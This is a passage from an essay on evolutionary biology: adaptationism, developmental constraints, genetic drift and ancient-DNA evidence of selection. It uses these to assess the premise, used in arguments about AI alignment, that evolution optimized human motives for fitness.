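A trait can be both a spandrel and an exaptation, because "spandrel" describes how a trait began and "exaptation" describes a change in its use. The clam *Corculum cardissa* provides an example. Gould and Lewontin describe Adolf Seilacher's work on a pattern of slanting lines in the ribs, colours and minerals of many molluscs' shells. The pattern probably results from the way the shell grows. In many species it can't be an adaptation for being seen, because the animals live buried in sediment or have an opaque layer over their colours. *Corculum cardissa*, however, lies with its flattened rear end facing up, and there the pattern forms translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell. Algae live under these triangles. The pattern is a spandrel that became an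 exaptation, and any later changes that selection favoured because they let in more light would be adaptations.

Dennett objected that every adaptation is an exaptation if we go back far enough, since no part of an animal has always had the same use. This is true, so the terms are useful only when we specify an effect and a period. For example, feathers are an exaptation for flight, but the lopsided shape of flight feathers, with a narrow leading edge, is an adaptation for it.

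"Vestigial" is also hard to apply because a structure can lose its original use and still be needed. Mammal embryos form gill arches like those that supported the gills of their distant ancestors. Mayr puts these arches in the same category as most vestigial organs, and explains that they persist because later development depends on them. Tissue from the arches forms parts of the jaw and middle ear, and some of these bones are clear exaptations.

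The human chin raises a different difficulty because it may not be a trait at all. Gould and Lewontin say that adaptationist studies begin by dividing an organism into parts and looking for the function of each. But the chin results from the interaction of two regions of growth in the lower jaw, one that holds the teeth and one that forms the bone below. If the upper region shrinks more than the lower one over evolutionary time, a chin will stick out even though selection has not favoured chins, and there would be no reason to expect it to have a function of its own.

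Mayr replied that the chin is still an indirect product of selection, because selection affects both regions of growth. He also doubted that most biologists divide up organisms so crudely, since they know that selection acts on whole individuals. But by the definitions above, such an indirect product is a spandrel. The chin would be an adaptation if people with more prominent chins had left more descendants because the chin itself helped them, perhaps by strengthening the jaw or making the face more attractive. If it began as a byproduct and only later helped people attract mates, it would be an exaptation. All three histories end with the same chin, so we cannot tell from its shape alone which is right.

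### What optimality models test

Much of the argument about optimization concerns optimality models. These mathematical models specify what an animal could do, which limits apply and what quantity the best behaviour would maximize. The quantity is usually something easier to measure than fitness, such as food collected per minute.

Suppose a parent bird catches its first insect 1 minute after it starts hunting, its second after 3 minutes, its third after 6 and its fourth after 12, because hunting gets harder as its beak fills. It can't hold more than four. If flying to the nest and back takes 6 minutes, loads of one, two, three and four insects give 0.14, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.22 insects per minute, so the model predicts that the bird will take three. If the flight takes 20 minutes, four is best.

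If real birds take only two, a researcher might conclude that the model left something out, such as the risk that chicks alone in the nest attract predators. Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, defend such models because they improve our understanding of adaptations and are not meant to show that selection produces optimal results. On this account, comparing the birds with the model tests a guess about what selection favoured and which limits applied, but assumes that selection shaped the behaviour.

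Adding predators after the fact looks rather like the second bluebird explanation, but the new model also predicts that birds with safer nests will bring home three insects, which could turn out to be false. Still, the models can't be completely separated from claims about nature. Godfrey-Smith notes that Maynard Smith thought the method could be useful even if nature doesn't optimize, but accepted that it would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that optimality models have a continuing role whatever happens to adaptationism.

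### Three kinds of adaptationism

Critics and defenders of adaptationism often argued about different claims because the word can mean several things. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes empirical, explanatory and methodological adaptationism, and points out that none of them logically implies another.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and present nearly everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation available to it, and that we can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone. *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) proposed a way to test a version of this claim. For each trait, researchers would compare a model that includes only selection with one that adds other factors, such as drift. If the selection-only model predicts the trait accurately and adding the other factors barely improves the prediction, selection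 is enough to explain the trait. Empirical adaptationism is true if this holds for most traits.

The test requires researchers to measure how closely a model's predictions fit the data and whether some individuals fit better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober searched the literature extensively and found only four analyses that did both, far too few to judge life in general. Other critics pointed out that a model containing only drift might sometimes predict a trait just as well, so Godfrey-Smith prefers to compare models of similar complexity. He would also count convergent evolution as evidence for adaptationism. If species with similar ways of life resemble each other more than they resemble their closer relatives, selection has overcome some of the effects of ancestry. Traits that follow ancestry regardless of how the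 animals live would be evidence against adaptationism.

Explanatory adaptationism holds that the most important question in biology is why organisms appear designed, and that selection is the answer. A person can hold this view and still think that selection accounts for very little of evolution. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the biologist Richard Dawkins often takes this position. If selection explained only 1% of changes in DNA, Dawkins could reply that this 1% built eyes and wings. Evidence that some other process can build an eye would count against the view, but no experiment could show that eyes are a more important subject than the other 99% of changes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura, who argued that most molecular evolution is neutral, thought that a true theory of molecular evolution was valuable even if it had nothing to do with adaptation.

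Methodological adaptationism is the advice that researchers should look for adaptation first, because this is the most productive way to study organisms even if the answer often turns out to be something else. The way to test this advice is to compare its record with that of other methods. Mayr credits the question "What is the function of this organ?" with every advance in physiology for centuries. His best example is William Harvey, who asked why veins have valves and went on to discover the circulation of the blood. But this was more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory. Harvey was asking what the valves do, which he could investigate in a living animal, and not why they evolved. The bluebird studies suggest that the method works less well when researchers can't check the answer so directly.

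Many biologists accept methodological and explanatory adaptationism but not empirical adaptationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mayr as an example. The opposite combination is also possible. The biologist George Williams used selection to explain a great deal but insisted that adaptation was an "onerous" concept that biologists should use only when the evidence required it.

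### How biologists test adaptive explanations

Biologists often test adaptive explanations by comparing species. Mayr praises a study of fleas whose bristles match the hair of the animals they live on. Unrelated fleas on the same kind of host have often evolved similar bristles, so an expert who sees a new species can guess something about its host. Selection explains this much better than repeated coincidence. Comparisons can also help decide between adaptive explanations. In many primates, males are larger than females, which may be because males fight over mates or because the sexes use different resources. A comparison across species supported the first explanation.

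Such comparisons can mislead if the species inherited the trait from a common ancestor. Ten related species with the same bristles may be evidence of only one evolutionary event. Researchers now use family trees of species to correct for this. They also use the trees to check that a trait appeared at a time consistent with the proposed cause, since a trait that is older than the problem it solves did not evolve to solve it.

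Experiments can rule out rival explanations, as the missing bluebird trial could have done. They can also show, as with the mice, that one trait changes when selection acts only on another. But they show only what a trait does now, or how selection would affect it now. Inferring the trait's origin also requires assuming that past conditions were similar.

Comparing the DNA of two species can provide evidence of past selection on a gene. Some changes to a gene alter the protein it encodes, while others don't, because the genetic code has more than one way to specify most of the protein's building blocks. Suppose that two species differ at 10% of the sites where a change would leave the protein the same, but at only 2% of the sites where a change would alter it. Selection has probably removed most of the changes that altered the protein. If the second figure were 20%, selection would probably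 have favoured some of them. We would expect roughly equal figures if selection had little effect on them. This comparison can show that selection acted on a gene, but not which of the gene's effects it favoured. To learn that, researchers need to know what the gene does in the body and in what environment it did so.

### What the objective premise requires

The objective premise is that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. The argument about AI concerns what humans want, so it requires that selection shaped our motives, not only our eyes or immune systems. This requirement is a form of empirical adaptationism, applied to human motives. Methodological adaptationism can't support it, because a rule to look for a function first doesn't imply that we will find one. Explanatory adaptationism can't either, because selection could be the only process that builds complex organs even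 if many human desires are byproducts of the brain it built.

Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, argues that evolutionary psychologists' adaptationism is closest to explanatory adaptationism and is a poor way to organize research on human behaviour. If he is right, the argument about AI took its central observation from a field whose main commitment is too weak to support the argument's premise.

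The more strictly we read "optimized", the more it takes to support the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is enough to explain the trait, which is the best available. Yudkowsky's sugar example requires only the second claim, which is plausible. His claim in *AGI Ruin* is closer to the third, and he applies it to human motives in general.

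A defender could reply that the claim is about the criterion for selection, not the traits that resulted. Selection favours whatever increases reproduction, even if some traits are byproducts or accidents. But this makes the human case weaker evidence for step 3 of the argument, that optimizing a mind for an objective does not by itself give it that objective. If selection favoured a desire because it led to more children, and people now satisfy the desire without having any, then optimization produced a motive that no longer reliably promotes fitness. If the desire was a byproduct from the start, selection never favoured it for any effect on fitness, so its failure to promote fitness now is much weaker evidence about what strong optimization of motives would do.

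To separate these cases, researchers would have to test motives one at a time, which is difficult with the methods above. Biologists can compare hunger and parental care across many species, but the wish to be remembered after death may exist only in humans. Desires leave no fossils, and any genetic influence on them is likely to involve many genes. Gould and Lewontin point out that when many genes affect a behaviour, selection on each gene may be so weak that chance determines which version of the gene spreads.

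## How development limits and biases what selection can produce

Selection can only spread variants that already exist, and every new variant of a body or brain has to be produced by development, the growth of a fertilized egg into an adult. A mutation changes an organism's genotype (its DNA), but selection acts mainly on its phenotype (its body and behaviour). Development determines which phenotype a changed genotype produces.

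In 1985 Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a ..." that arises from the way an organism develops. The definition covers variants that never appear because no mutation produces them. Dawkins wrote, for example, that no mammal will grow wings like an angel's unless mammalian embryos are able to change in that way. It also covers variants that are possible but rare because few mutations lead to them, and traits that are linked, so that a mutation that changes one also changes another.

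A link between two traits is a trade-off when improving one makes the other worse. A fish with a fixed supply of yolk can lay more eggs only by making each one smaller. Not every trade-off is a developmental constraint. This one comes from the limited yolk, so the fish would face it no matter how its embryos grew.

### Limits on form and limits on adaptation

If no living animal has a certain form, development may be unable to produce it, or selection may have removed it. To separate these explanations, the biologist Pere Alberch imagined breeding one species for many generations, with as little selection and as much mutation as possible, to see what forms appeared. If they filled the gaps between existing forms, selection had kept those gaps empty. Alberch expected most of the gaps to remain.

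Amundson (1994), in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, uses the spirals of plants to show that a limit of this kind need not be harmful. The seeds in a sunflower head form left and right spirals, whose counts are usually neighbouring numbers in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8..., each the sum of the previous two). Leaves around a stem follow the same series. Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, suggested that this helps keep leaves from shading each other, because the series approaches an angle of about 137.5 degrees between successive leaves, at which no leaf would sit exactly above another. But plants with the low-numbered patterns, whose leaves often overlap, are much more common, and infinitely many other angles would prevent exact overlap equally well.

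In 1977 G.J. Mitchison explained the spiral arrangement of leaves by how stems grow. His model assumes that the growing tip and the existing leaves give off a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby. Each new leaf forms at the first place where the substance is weak enough, and Fibonacci spirals result whether or not they help the plant. In 1988 K.J. Niklas simulated plants with different spirals and found that some caught less light than others. But the plants could make up the difference by spacing their leaves further apart or tilting them. Niklas concluded that the spiral was not strictly a developmental constraint.

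Amundson replies that plants produce only certain patterns, which is a constraint on form even if it is not a constraint on adaptation. Maynard Smith's definition concerns form and does not mention adaptation. To infer that a limit on form has left an organism worse off, we also need reason to think that one of the missing variants would have been better.

### Selection on linked traits

For traits that vary by degrees, such as height, biologists often predict the response to selection with this equation:

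Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average value of each trait over one generation. The selection gradients, β, measure how much relative fitness rises with each extra unit of a trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and covariances, which measure how much inherited differences in two traits go together.

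Suppose that a grazing animal would do better with longer legs and slightly better with a shorter neck, so that the gradients are 0.5 for leg length and −0.1 for neck length. Both traits have a variance of 1. Many of the genes that lengthen the legs also lengthen the neck, which gives a covariance of 0.8. The changes in one generation are:

- Legs: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.42
- Neck: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.30

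Selection favors shorter necks, but necks get longer because selection for long legs affects them more than direct selection does. Without the covariance between leg and neck length, necks would have shortened by 0.10. A biologist who saw only that necks had lengthened might look for the advantage of a long neck.

The side effect may not last. As legs approach their best length, the selection gradient on them falls towards zero, and the weak selection for shorter necks begins to show. If a single best combination of leg and neck length stays the same for long enough, the population will reach it by an indirect route. But this requires some heritable variation in neck length that is independent of leg length. If the covariance were 1, every inherited difference in leg length would come with an equal difference in neck length, and selection could not change one without the other.

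### Breeding butterflies against a correlation

Breeders can test whether such variation exists by selecting for combinations that a correlation makes rare. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, compare two experiments of this kind on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre surrounded by rings of black and gold. If one eyespot is unusually large or unusually gold, the butterfly's other eyespots tend to be too.

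One experiment concerned the size of two eyespots on the upper side of the forewing, and the other concerned the colour of two eyespots on the underside of the hindwing. In some lines the researchers selected along the correlation, for example for two large eyespots. In others they selected against it, for one large and one small eyespot or for one gold and one black. They kept two separate lines for each direction, as well as unselected lines for comparison. In each of ten generations, they typically measured about 200 females per line and bred from the 35 or 40 closest to the target.

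The table gives the lines' responses as the change in an eyespot for each unit of selection that the researchers applied.

| Trait | Genetic correlation between the two eyespots | Response along the correlation | Response against the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Selection easily separated the eyespots' sizes, soon producing combinations of large and small eyespots that no butterfly in the starting population had. It hardly separated their colours, even though colour had heritable variation, since ten generations of selection along the correlation between the eyespots' colours moved them two to three standard deviations away from the unselected lines.

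Since the two correlations were similar, Allen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how eyespots develop. Size depends on a chemical signal from the centre of the eyespot, and each centre appears to have its own genetic control. Colour depends on how strong the signal must be to turn the surrounding cells black instead of gold, and large areas of the wing seem to share that threshold. To check this, the researchers pierced the forewings of pupae where no eyespot normally forms, which makes one grow there. These extra eyespots differed in colour between lines bred for gold hindwing eyespots and lines bred for black ones, although nobody had selected for colour in that part of the wing.

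The explanation is plausible but not certain. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the size experiment may have benefited from rare gene variants that had no equivalent for colour. The correlation for colour also has a standard error of 0.15, so its true value could be close to 1. In that case, Δz = Gβ would predict the failure to separate the colours, and the shared threshold would explain why the correlation was so high. In other species of the genus, eyespots on the same wing also differ in size but not in colour. This pattern fits a long-lasting constraint, but selection for matching colours could also produce it.

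### Common variants arrive first

Variants that development can produce may still arise too rarely for selection to act on them. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, study this with RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit that folds as some of its units pair with others. Here the genotype is the sequence of units and the phenotype is the folded shape, which a computer can calculate. The roughly 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 units fold into only 11,219 shapes, and most sequences fold into a small fraction of those shapes. A random mutation is therefore much more likely to produce some shapes than others.

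Schaper and Louis found that the typical wait for a shape to appear is inversely proportional to the share of mutations that produce it. Suppose a population has 100 new mutants in each generation, and one mutation in 1,000 produces shape A while one in 10 million produces shape B. A then appears about every 10 generations and B about every 100,000.

Even a beneficial mutation usually dies out by chance. Suppose mutation A gives a 1% advantage and arises once every 10 generations, while mutation B gives a 10% advantage but arises only once every 100,000 generations. Haldane's formula implies that A will need about 50 appearances, or 500 generations, to escape early extinction. B will need only about five appearances, but they will take 500,000 generations. A will therefore almost certainly spread first, and the environment may change before B spreads.

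The differences were even larger in the RNA simulations. A simulated population found the most common shapes in about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, it had found only about 57% of the shapes that were one mutation away from some version of its starting sequence. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over 10 trillion generations.

Schaper and Louis also tested two competing shapes, using RNA 12 units long. Both shapes were fitter than the starting one, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. They call this effect "the arrival of the frequent". It weakened when they raised the mutation rate, because the rare shape then appeared more often.

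### A bias towards simple shapes

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that the phenotypes mutations produce most often tend to be simple. They use the analogy of a monkey at a typewriter, which has almost no chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, 21 characters are enough for an instruction to print "01" 500 times. Strings that a short program can print therefore turn up far more often than strings that need a long one. A genotype resembles a program, and a symmetrical structure needs a shorter program because the same instructions can serve for several parts.

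To test the idea, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made of square tiles, with a genome that specified which edges stick together. All shapes with 16 tiles were equally fit, and fitter than any other shape. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. Selection explains why the winning shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetrical.

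Natural molecules show a similar pattern. An RNA molecule of 30 units could fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. How often a shape occurs in the database correlates at 0.71 with how often random sequences fold into it. The researchers also varied 156 chemical quantities in a model of the cycle that controls yeast cell division. The pattern found in real yeast was the simplest and most common that the model produced.

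The 2026 review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* lists the uneven supply of phenotypes and the bias towards simple ones among the properties that many such systems share. It also describes how a large set of genotypes with the same phenotype can keep a population from reaching fitter alternatives.

Selection can also produce simple traits, so a trait's simplicity does not prove that development favoured it. In the model in *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), simple variants spread first because they begin with the highest average fitness, and more successful variants of a different complexity later replace them.

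It is also unclear how far these results apply beyond molecules. Johnston and colleagues mention a similar bias in neural networks, but they warn that it may be weak for biological traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures he designed as a simplified model of how bodies develop. It adds that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get, because researchers have much less data and the systems are harder to analyse. Human motives probably depend on many genes, so the covariances in G may matter more for them than a bias towards simplicity.

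### The adaptationist reply

Few adaptationists deny that development has limits. Dawkins, for example, counts a lack of suitable genetic variation among the reasons organisms are imperfect. In *Constraints on Perfection*, he describes the dispute as being about whether we should assume that any trait large enough to notice is a product of selection. The foraging researchers David Stephens and John Krebs argued that biologists need adaptationist models even to discover constraints, because they find a constraint when an animal does worse than the model predicts. Amundson rejects this for constraints on form, because embryologists can work out which arrangements of digits a limb cannot grow by studying how limbs develop, without knowing which arrangement would be best.

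A more serious reply is that constraints can evolve. Allen and colleagues accept that selection can change the links between traits. For example, past selection for matching eyespots could have brought together gene variants that each enlarge several eyespots. Selection can also maintain a constraint. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, attributes the stability of animal body plans to the close connections between developing parts. A mutation that disturbs these connections almost always does harm elsewhere in the body, and selection removes it. In such cases development does produce the variant, and the lack of change is partly due to selection.

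But selection can only reshape development using variants that development already produces. It also favours changes that help at the time, whether or not they make other useful variants easier to produce later. The reply is right that constraints need not be permanent, but the supply of variants still affects the result at each stage.

Adaptationists can also say that selection explains why organisms suit their surroundings. A biased supply of mutations would make simple RNA shapes common whether or not they were useful. Mitchison's model accounts for the spiral arrangement of leaves, but if the leaves also have a tilt that makes up for lost light, selection is the natural explanation for the tilt. These examples support explanatory adaptationism, but they do not show that selection alone determines most traits.

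Amundson also distinguishes "soft" from "hard" adaptationism. Soft adaptationists hold that all traits affect fitness, or would if they varied. Hard adaptationists also hold that selection explains why organisms have those traits and can overcome any developmental constraint. A soft adaptationist who believes in strong constraints should expect those constraints to leave organisms less well adapted than they might have been.

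Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, argues that neither "constraint" nor "bias" accurately describes the role of development in evolution. Without development there would be no bodies for selection to act on, but both words can suggest that every conceivable variant would then be available.

### Available variation and the objective premise

In Δz = Gβ, fitness enters through β and the available variation through G. Two populations under the same selection can therefore change in different ways if their available variation differs, and they may never converge if several combinations of traits work well. This makes the objective premise much less plausible if it means that reproductive success settled what humans would be like, even if it was the only criterion of selection.

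Developmental limits affect what the human case can show about optimization. Suppose that no mutation available to our ancestors would have produced a brain that aimed at fitness itself. Then no one would have had a desire for fitness, and selection could not have favoured a desire for food or sex over it. The human case would still support the weak reading, that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from the criterion of selection. It would support the strong reading only if it were likely that training an AI system also fails to produce the intended goal as a candidate, or rejects that goal for some other reason.

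We don't know how much development limited human motives. In the grazing animal example, we could tell that the longer neck was a side effect only because we knew both G and β. Nobody has measured either one for curiosity or the love of music in the populations where those motives evolved.

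## Genetic drift and traits that selection did not choose

The equation Δz = Gβ predicts how selection will change a trait on average, but genetic drift also changes allele frequencies. Drift limits how finely selection can adjust a trait.

### How drift works

Suppose ten people live on an island. They have 20 copies of some gene between them, ten of allele A and ten of allele B, and the difference has no effect on fitness. Each child gets one of its mother's two copies and one of its father's, at random. If the population stays at ten, determining the next generation's 20 copies is much like tossing a coin 20 times. The chance of getting exactly ten copies of each allele is about 18%.

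If the next generation has 12 copies of A, nothing pushes the number back towards 10. The coin now comes up A 60% of the time, so the most likely number in the generation after that is 12. The number keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 20. When one allele has replaced all the others, biologists say it has reached fixation.

Each copy present at the start is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later copies, so a neutral allele's chance of fixation equals its initial share of the copies. A new neutral mutation on the island begins as one copy in 20, so its chance is 5%. In a population of *N* people, the chance is 1/(2*N*).

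Drift is weaker in large populations for the same reason that the share of heads varies less in 20,000 coin tosses than in 20. In one generation, an allele that starts at 50% typically changes by about 11 percentage points among ten people, but by only 0.35 points among 10,000. These changes add up slowly. In a population that stays at 10,000, the few new neutral mutations that reach fixation take about 40,000 generations on average, which is over a million years in humans.

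### Kimura's formula

Kimura worked out the chance that a new mutation reaches fixation when both selection and drift act on it:

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

Here *s* is the advantage that one copy of the mutation gives its carrier (two copies give twice as much), e is about 2.718, and the effective population size is equal to *N*. As *s* approaches zero, the formula approaches 1/(2*N*), the result for a neutral mutation. When a mutation is clearly beneficial and the population is large, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the result is about 2*s*, as Haldane found. For a population of 10,000, the formula gives these results:

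| Effect of one copy on fitness | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 0.0198 | 396 times as likely |
| +0.01% | 0.00020 | 4.1 times as likely |
| +0.001% | 0.000061 | 1.2 times as likely |
| None | 0.00005 | – |
| −0.001% | 0.000041 | 81% as likely |
| −0.01% | 0.0000037 | 7% as likely |
| −0.1% | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

Selection almost never lets a mutation with a 0.1% disadvantage reach fixation, but it barely affects one with a disadvantage of 0.001%.

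A harmful mutation's chance of becoming fixed, relative to a neutral mutation's, depends mostly on the population size (*N*) multiplied by the mutation's disadvantage (*s*). In a population of 1,000, a mutation with a 0.01% disadvantage is 81% as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. The same is true of a mutation with a 0.001% disadvantage in a population of 10,000. In a population of a million, neither mutation would have any real chance of becoming fixed.

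### The neutral and nearly neutral theories

In 1968 Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most genetic variation within species, and most genetic differences between them, come from the drift of neutral mutations. Jack Lester King and Thomas Jukes argued for a similar view a year later in their paper "Non-Darwinian Evolution". The theory allows for many mutations to be harmful, because selection removes these quickly and they contribute little to the differences that last.

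The theory predicts that neutral differences build up at the neutral mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. If each copy of a gene has a chance *u* of a neutral mutation per generation, a population of *N* people produces 2*Nu* such mutations, and each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of fixation. Multiplying the two gives *u*. Population size cancels out because a larger population produces more mutations, but each is less likely to spread to everyone.

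In 1973 Tomoko Ohta, a colleague of Kimura's, extended his neutral theory to slightly harmful mutations. In her nearly neutral theory, a mutation that selection would remove from a large population can drift to fixation in a small one. Small populations should therefore accumulate more of these mutations.

John Gillespie, the best-known opponent of the neutral theory, thought that beneficial mutations play a much larger part in molecular evolution. He also emphasized balancing selection, which keeps several alleles of a gene in a population instead of letting one replace the rest. Both sides could accept the arithmetic in the table, but they disagreed about how many mutations belong in each row.

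### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch used the same reasoning to explain why selection stops improving a trait before it is perfect. As a trait gets better, the next improvement usually adds less to fitness. Eventually an improvement's advantage is so small that whether it spreads depends on drift, and slightly harmful mutations can spread almost as easily. Lynch called this limit the drift barrier.

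Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the rate to zero. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains Lynch's answer for species that reproduce sexually. An allele that raises the mutation rate lowers its carriers' fitness by roughly as much as the extra mutations from a single generation do, because most of those mutations are on other chromosomes and inheritance soon separates them from the allele. Suppose an allele causes one extra harmful mutation in every 100 births, and each such mutation lowers fitness by 0.1%. The allele then has a disadvantage of only 0.001%, so in a population of 10,000 it is 81% as likely to reach fixation as a neutral allele.

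If Lynch is right, species with larger effective populations should have lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that this holds between vertebrates and single-celled organisms that have huge effective populations. Their rates per generation differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It is less clear that the theory explains differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

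Selection may instead favour a mutation rate above zero. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* points out that copying DNA more accurately takes time and energy, and that some mutations are beneficial. A strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* also seems to challenge Lynch's explanation, because disabling a single gene lowers its mutation rate. *E. coli* populations are so large that selection should have spread this improvement long ago. But *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports that the strain also reaches lower numbers when crowded, so the change may not be an improvement overall.

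The drift barrier may also apply to traits of the whole organism, such as lifespan. *Longevity and the drift barrier* uses a model of organisms that do not age to work out under what conditions a mutation that kills its carriers at a particular age could spread. If only 0.001% of all reproduction happens after that age, because so few individuals live that long, the mutation is nearly neutral even though it is fatal. Drift would then set an upper limit on lifespan.

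### The human genome and human population size

Estimates of how much of the human genome is under selection mostly measure selection against harmful mutations. Researchers can compare mammals' genomes to find stretches where insertions and deletions of DNA are rarer than expected by chance. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* uses this method and estimates that such selection constrains 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome. Some earlier estimates were as low as 5%, partly because they missed DNA that is constrained in humans but not in the species used for comparison. Of roughly 250 million constrained human bases (the units of DNA), only 69 million are also constrained in mice. Errors in aligning the genomes of different species had pushed other estimates up to 10% or 15%.

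*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimates that mutations are harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the bases that don't encode proteins. This estimate is little help in working out what share of human traits selection shaped. Even 8% of the genome is easily enough DNA to build a brain, and much of the rest may not affect any trait.

To find where the drift barrier lies for humans, we also need the long-term effective population size. Researchers usually estimate it from genetic diversity. In an idealized population of *N* individuals, two copies of a gene descend from a common ancestor that lived on average 2*N* generations ago. Mutations have since accumulated along both lines of descent, so the copies should differ at a fraction 4*Nμ* of their bases, where *μ* is the mutation rate per base per generation.

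Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one base in 1,000. *Including diverse and admixed populations in genetic epidemiology research* gives a mutation rate of about one in 100 million per base per generation, which, combined with that difference, implies an effective population size of 25,000. Earlier researchers got the familiar figure of 10,000 by using a rate about two and a half times as high, based on comparisons with chimpanzees. A mutation with a fitness disadvantage of 0.001% is 58% as likely as a neutral one to reach fixation if the effective size is 25,000, and 81% as likely if it is 10,000.

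Both numbers summarize a history that includes periods when the population was very small, such as when the ancestors of non-Africans left Africa. Selection also reduces diversity, because removing a harmful mutation also removes neutral variants near it on the chromosome. *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* (Simon and Coop, 2024) cites estimates that this effect alone has lowered human diversity by 20% or more.

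### Ancient DNA and recent selection

DNA from ancient skeletons allows researchers to follow alleles through time, but they must distinguish selection from both drift and gene flow, the arrival of alleles with migrants. For example, an allele of the gene *FUT2* that protects against some viruses rose from about 2% to 50% in Europe over 300 generations. *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture* assumes an effective population of 10,000 and calculates that drift would typically have changed the frequency by only 2.4 percentage points. But farmers from the Near East had largely replaced Europe's hunter-gatherers by then, and they probably carried the allele at about 31%. Selection therefore has to explain much less of the rise than the comparison with drift alone suggests.

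Simon and Coop tried to separate the causes of genetic change across the whole genome. Their method relies on a difference between drift and selection: drift in one period does not predict drift in the next, whereas steady selection keeps changing an allele's frequency in the same direction. Gene flow can also do this, so they used estimates of people's ancestry to subtract its effect. They studied 793 ancient people from England and Wales, modern Britons, and a smaller series from Bohemia.

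In Britain, gene flow explained about 60% of the change in allele frequencies after the arrival of people with steppe ancestry, and a smaller share of the total later on. In Bohemia it explained about 90%. Most of the rest appeared to be drift. Simon and Coop found no lasting effect of selection in their main test, but they also examined the parts of the genome where selection on one site should most affect its neighbours. Frequencies there had changed slightly more than elsewhere, and they estimated from this that selection contributed about 3% of the change across the genome. They acknowledge that their main test could miss selection that often changes direction.

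Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, looked for selection on individual alleles instead. They used DNA from 15,836 ancient people, 10,016 of them newly reported, and 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for genetic relatedness. At 479 places in the genome, they estimated the probability of directional selection (selection that keeps favoring the same allele) to be above 99%. The typical strength was 0.86% per generation, far above the drift barrier. With a looser cutoff, at which they expected half the results to be false, they projected at least 3,800 cases.

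Akbari and colleagues attribute only 2.16% of the change in allele frequencies to directional selection. Yet David Reich, who led the research, said in Dwarkesh's interview *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that natural selection "is everywhere". Both claims can be true because the genome has millions of variants whose frequencies have changed a great deal, so even a small share of that change can include thousands of cases of selection.

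How many of the cases count as real depends partly on a statistical choice. The raw scores were too high across the genome, and the usual correction would have divided them by about 2.2. Akbari and colleagues divided by 1.51 because they thought real selection caused some of the excess. They supported this by showing that variants with higher scores were more often linked to traits in living people, until the proportion levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants. They took the levelling off to mean that nearly all variants beyond that point were under selection. In simulations, only directional selection produced this pattern.

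Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 31 signals of selection in 7,244 people from five regions, 24 of them in Europe. They say that studies of Europe rank the candidates in a similar order and report different numbers of them mainly because they use different significance thresholds. They think many more variants were probably under weak selection, but consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify them.

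Selection also changed direction. Akbari and colleagues found that an allele of the gene *TYK2* rose in frequency from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. People with two copies are highly susceptible to tuberculosis, so selection may have reversed because different diseases became common.

In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks takes the study to confirm his earlier model, in which human evolution accelerated because growing populations supplied more useful mutations. But at most about a third of the signals fit a new mutation that selection has favoured ever since it arose. Most of the others involve older variants on which selection must have changed, which points more to new diets, diseases and ways of life than to a larger supply of mutations.

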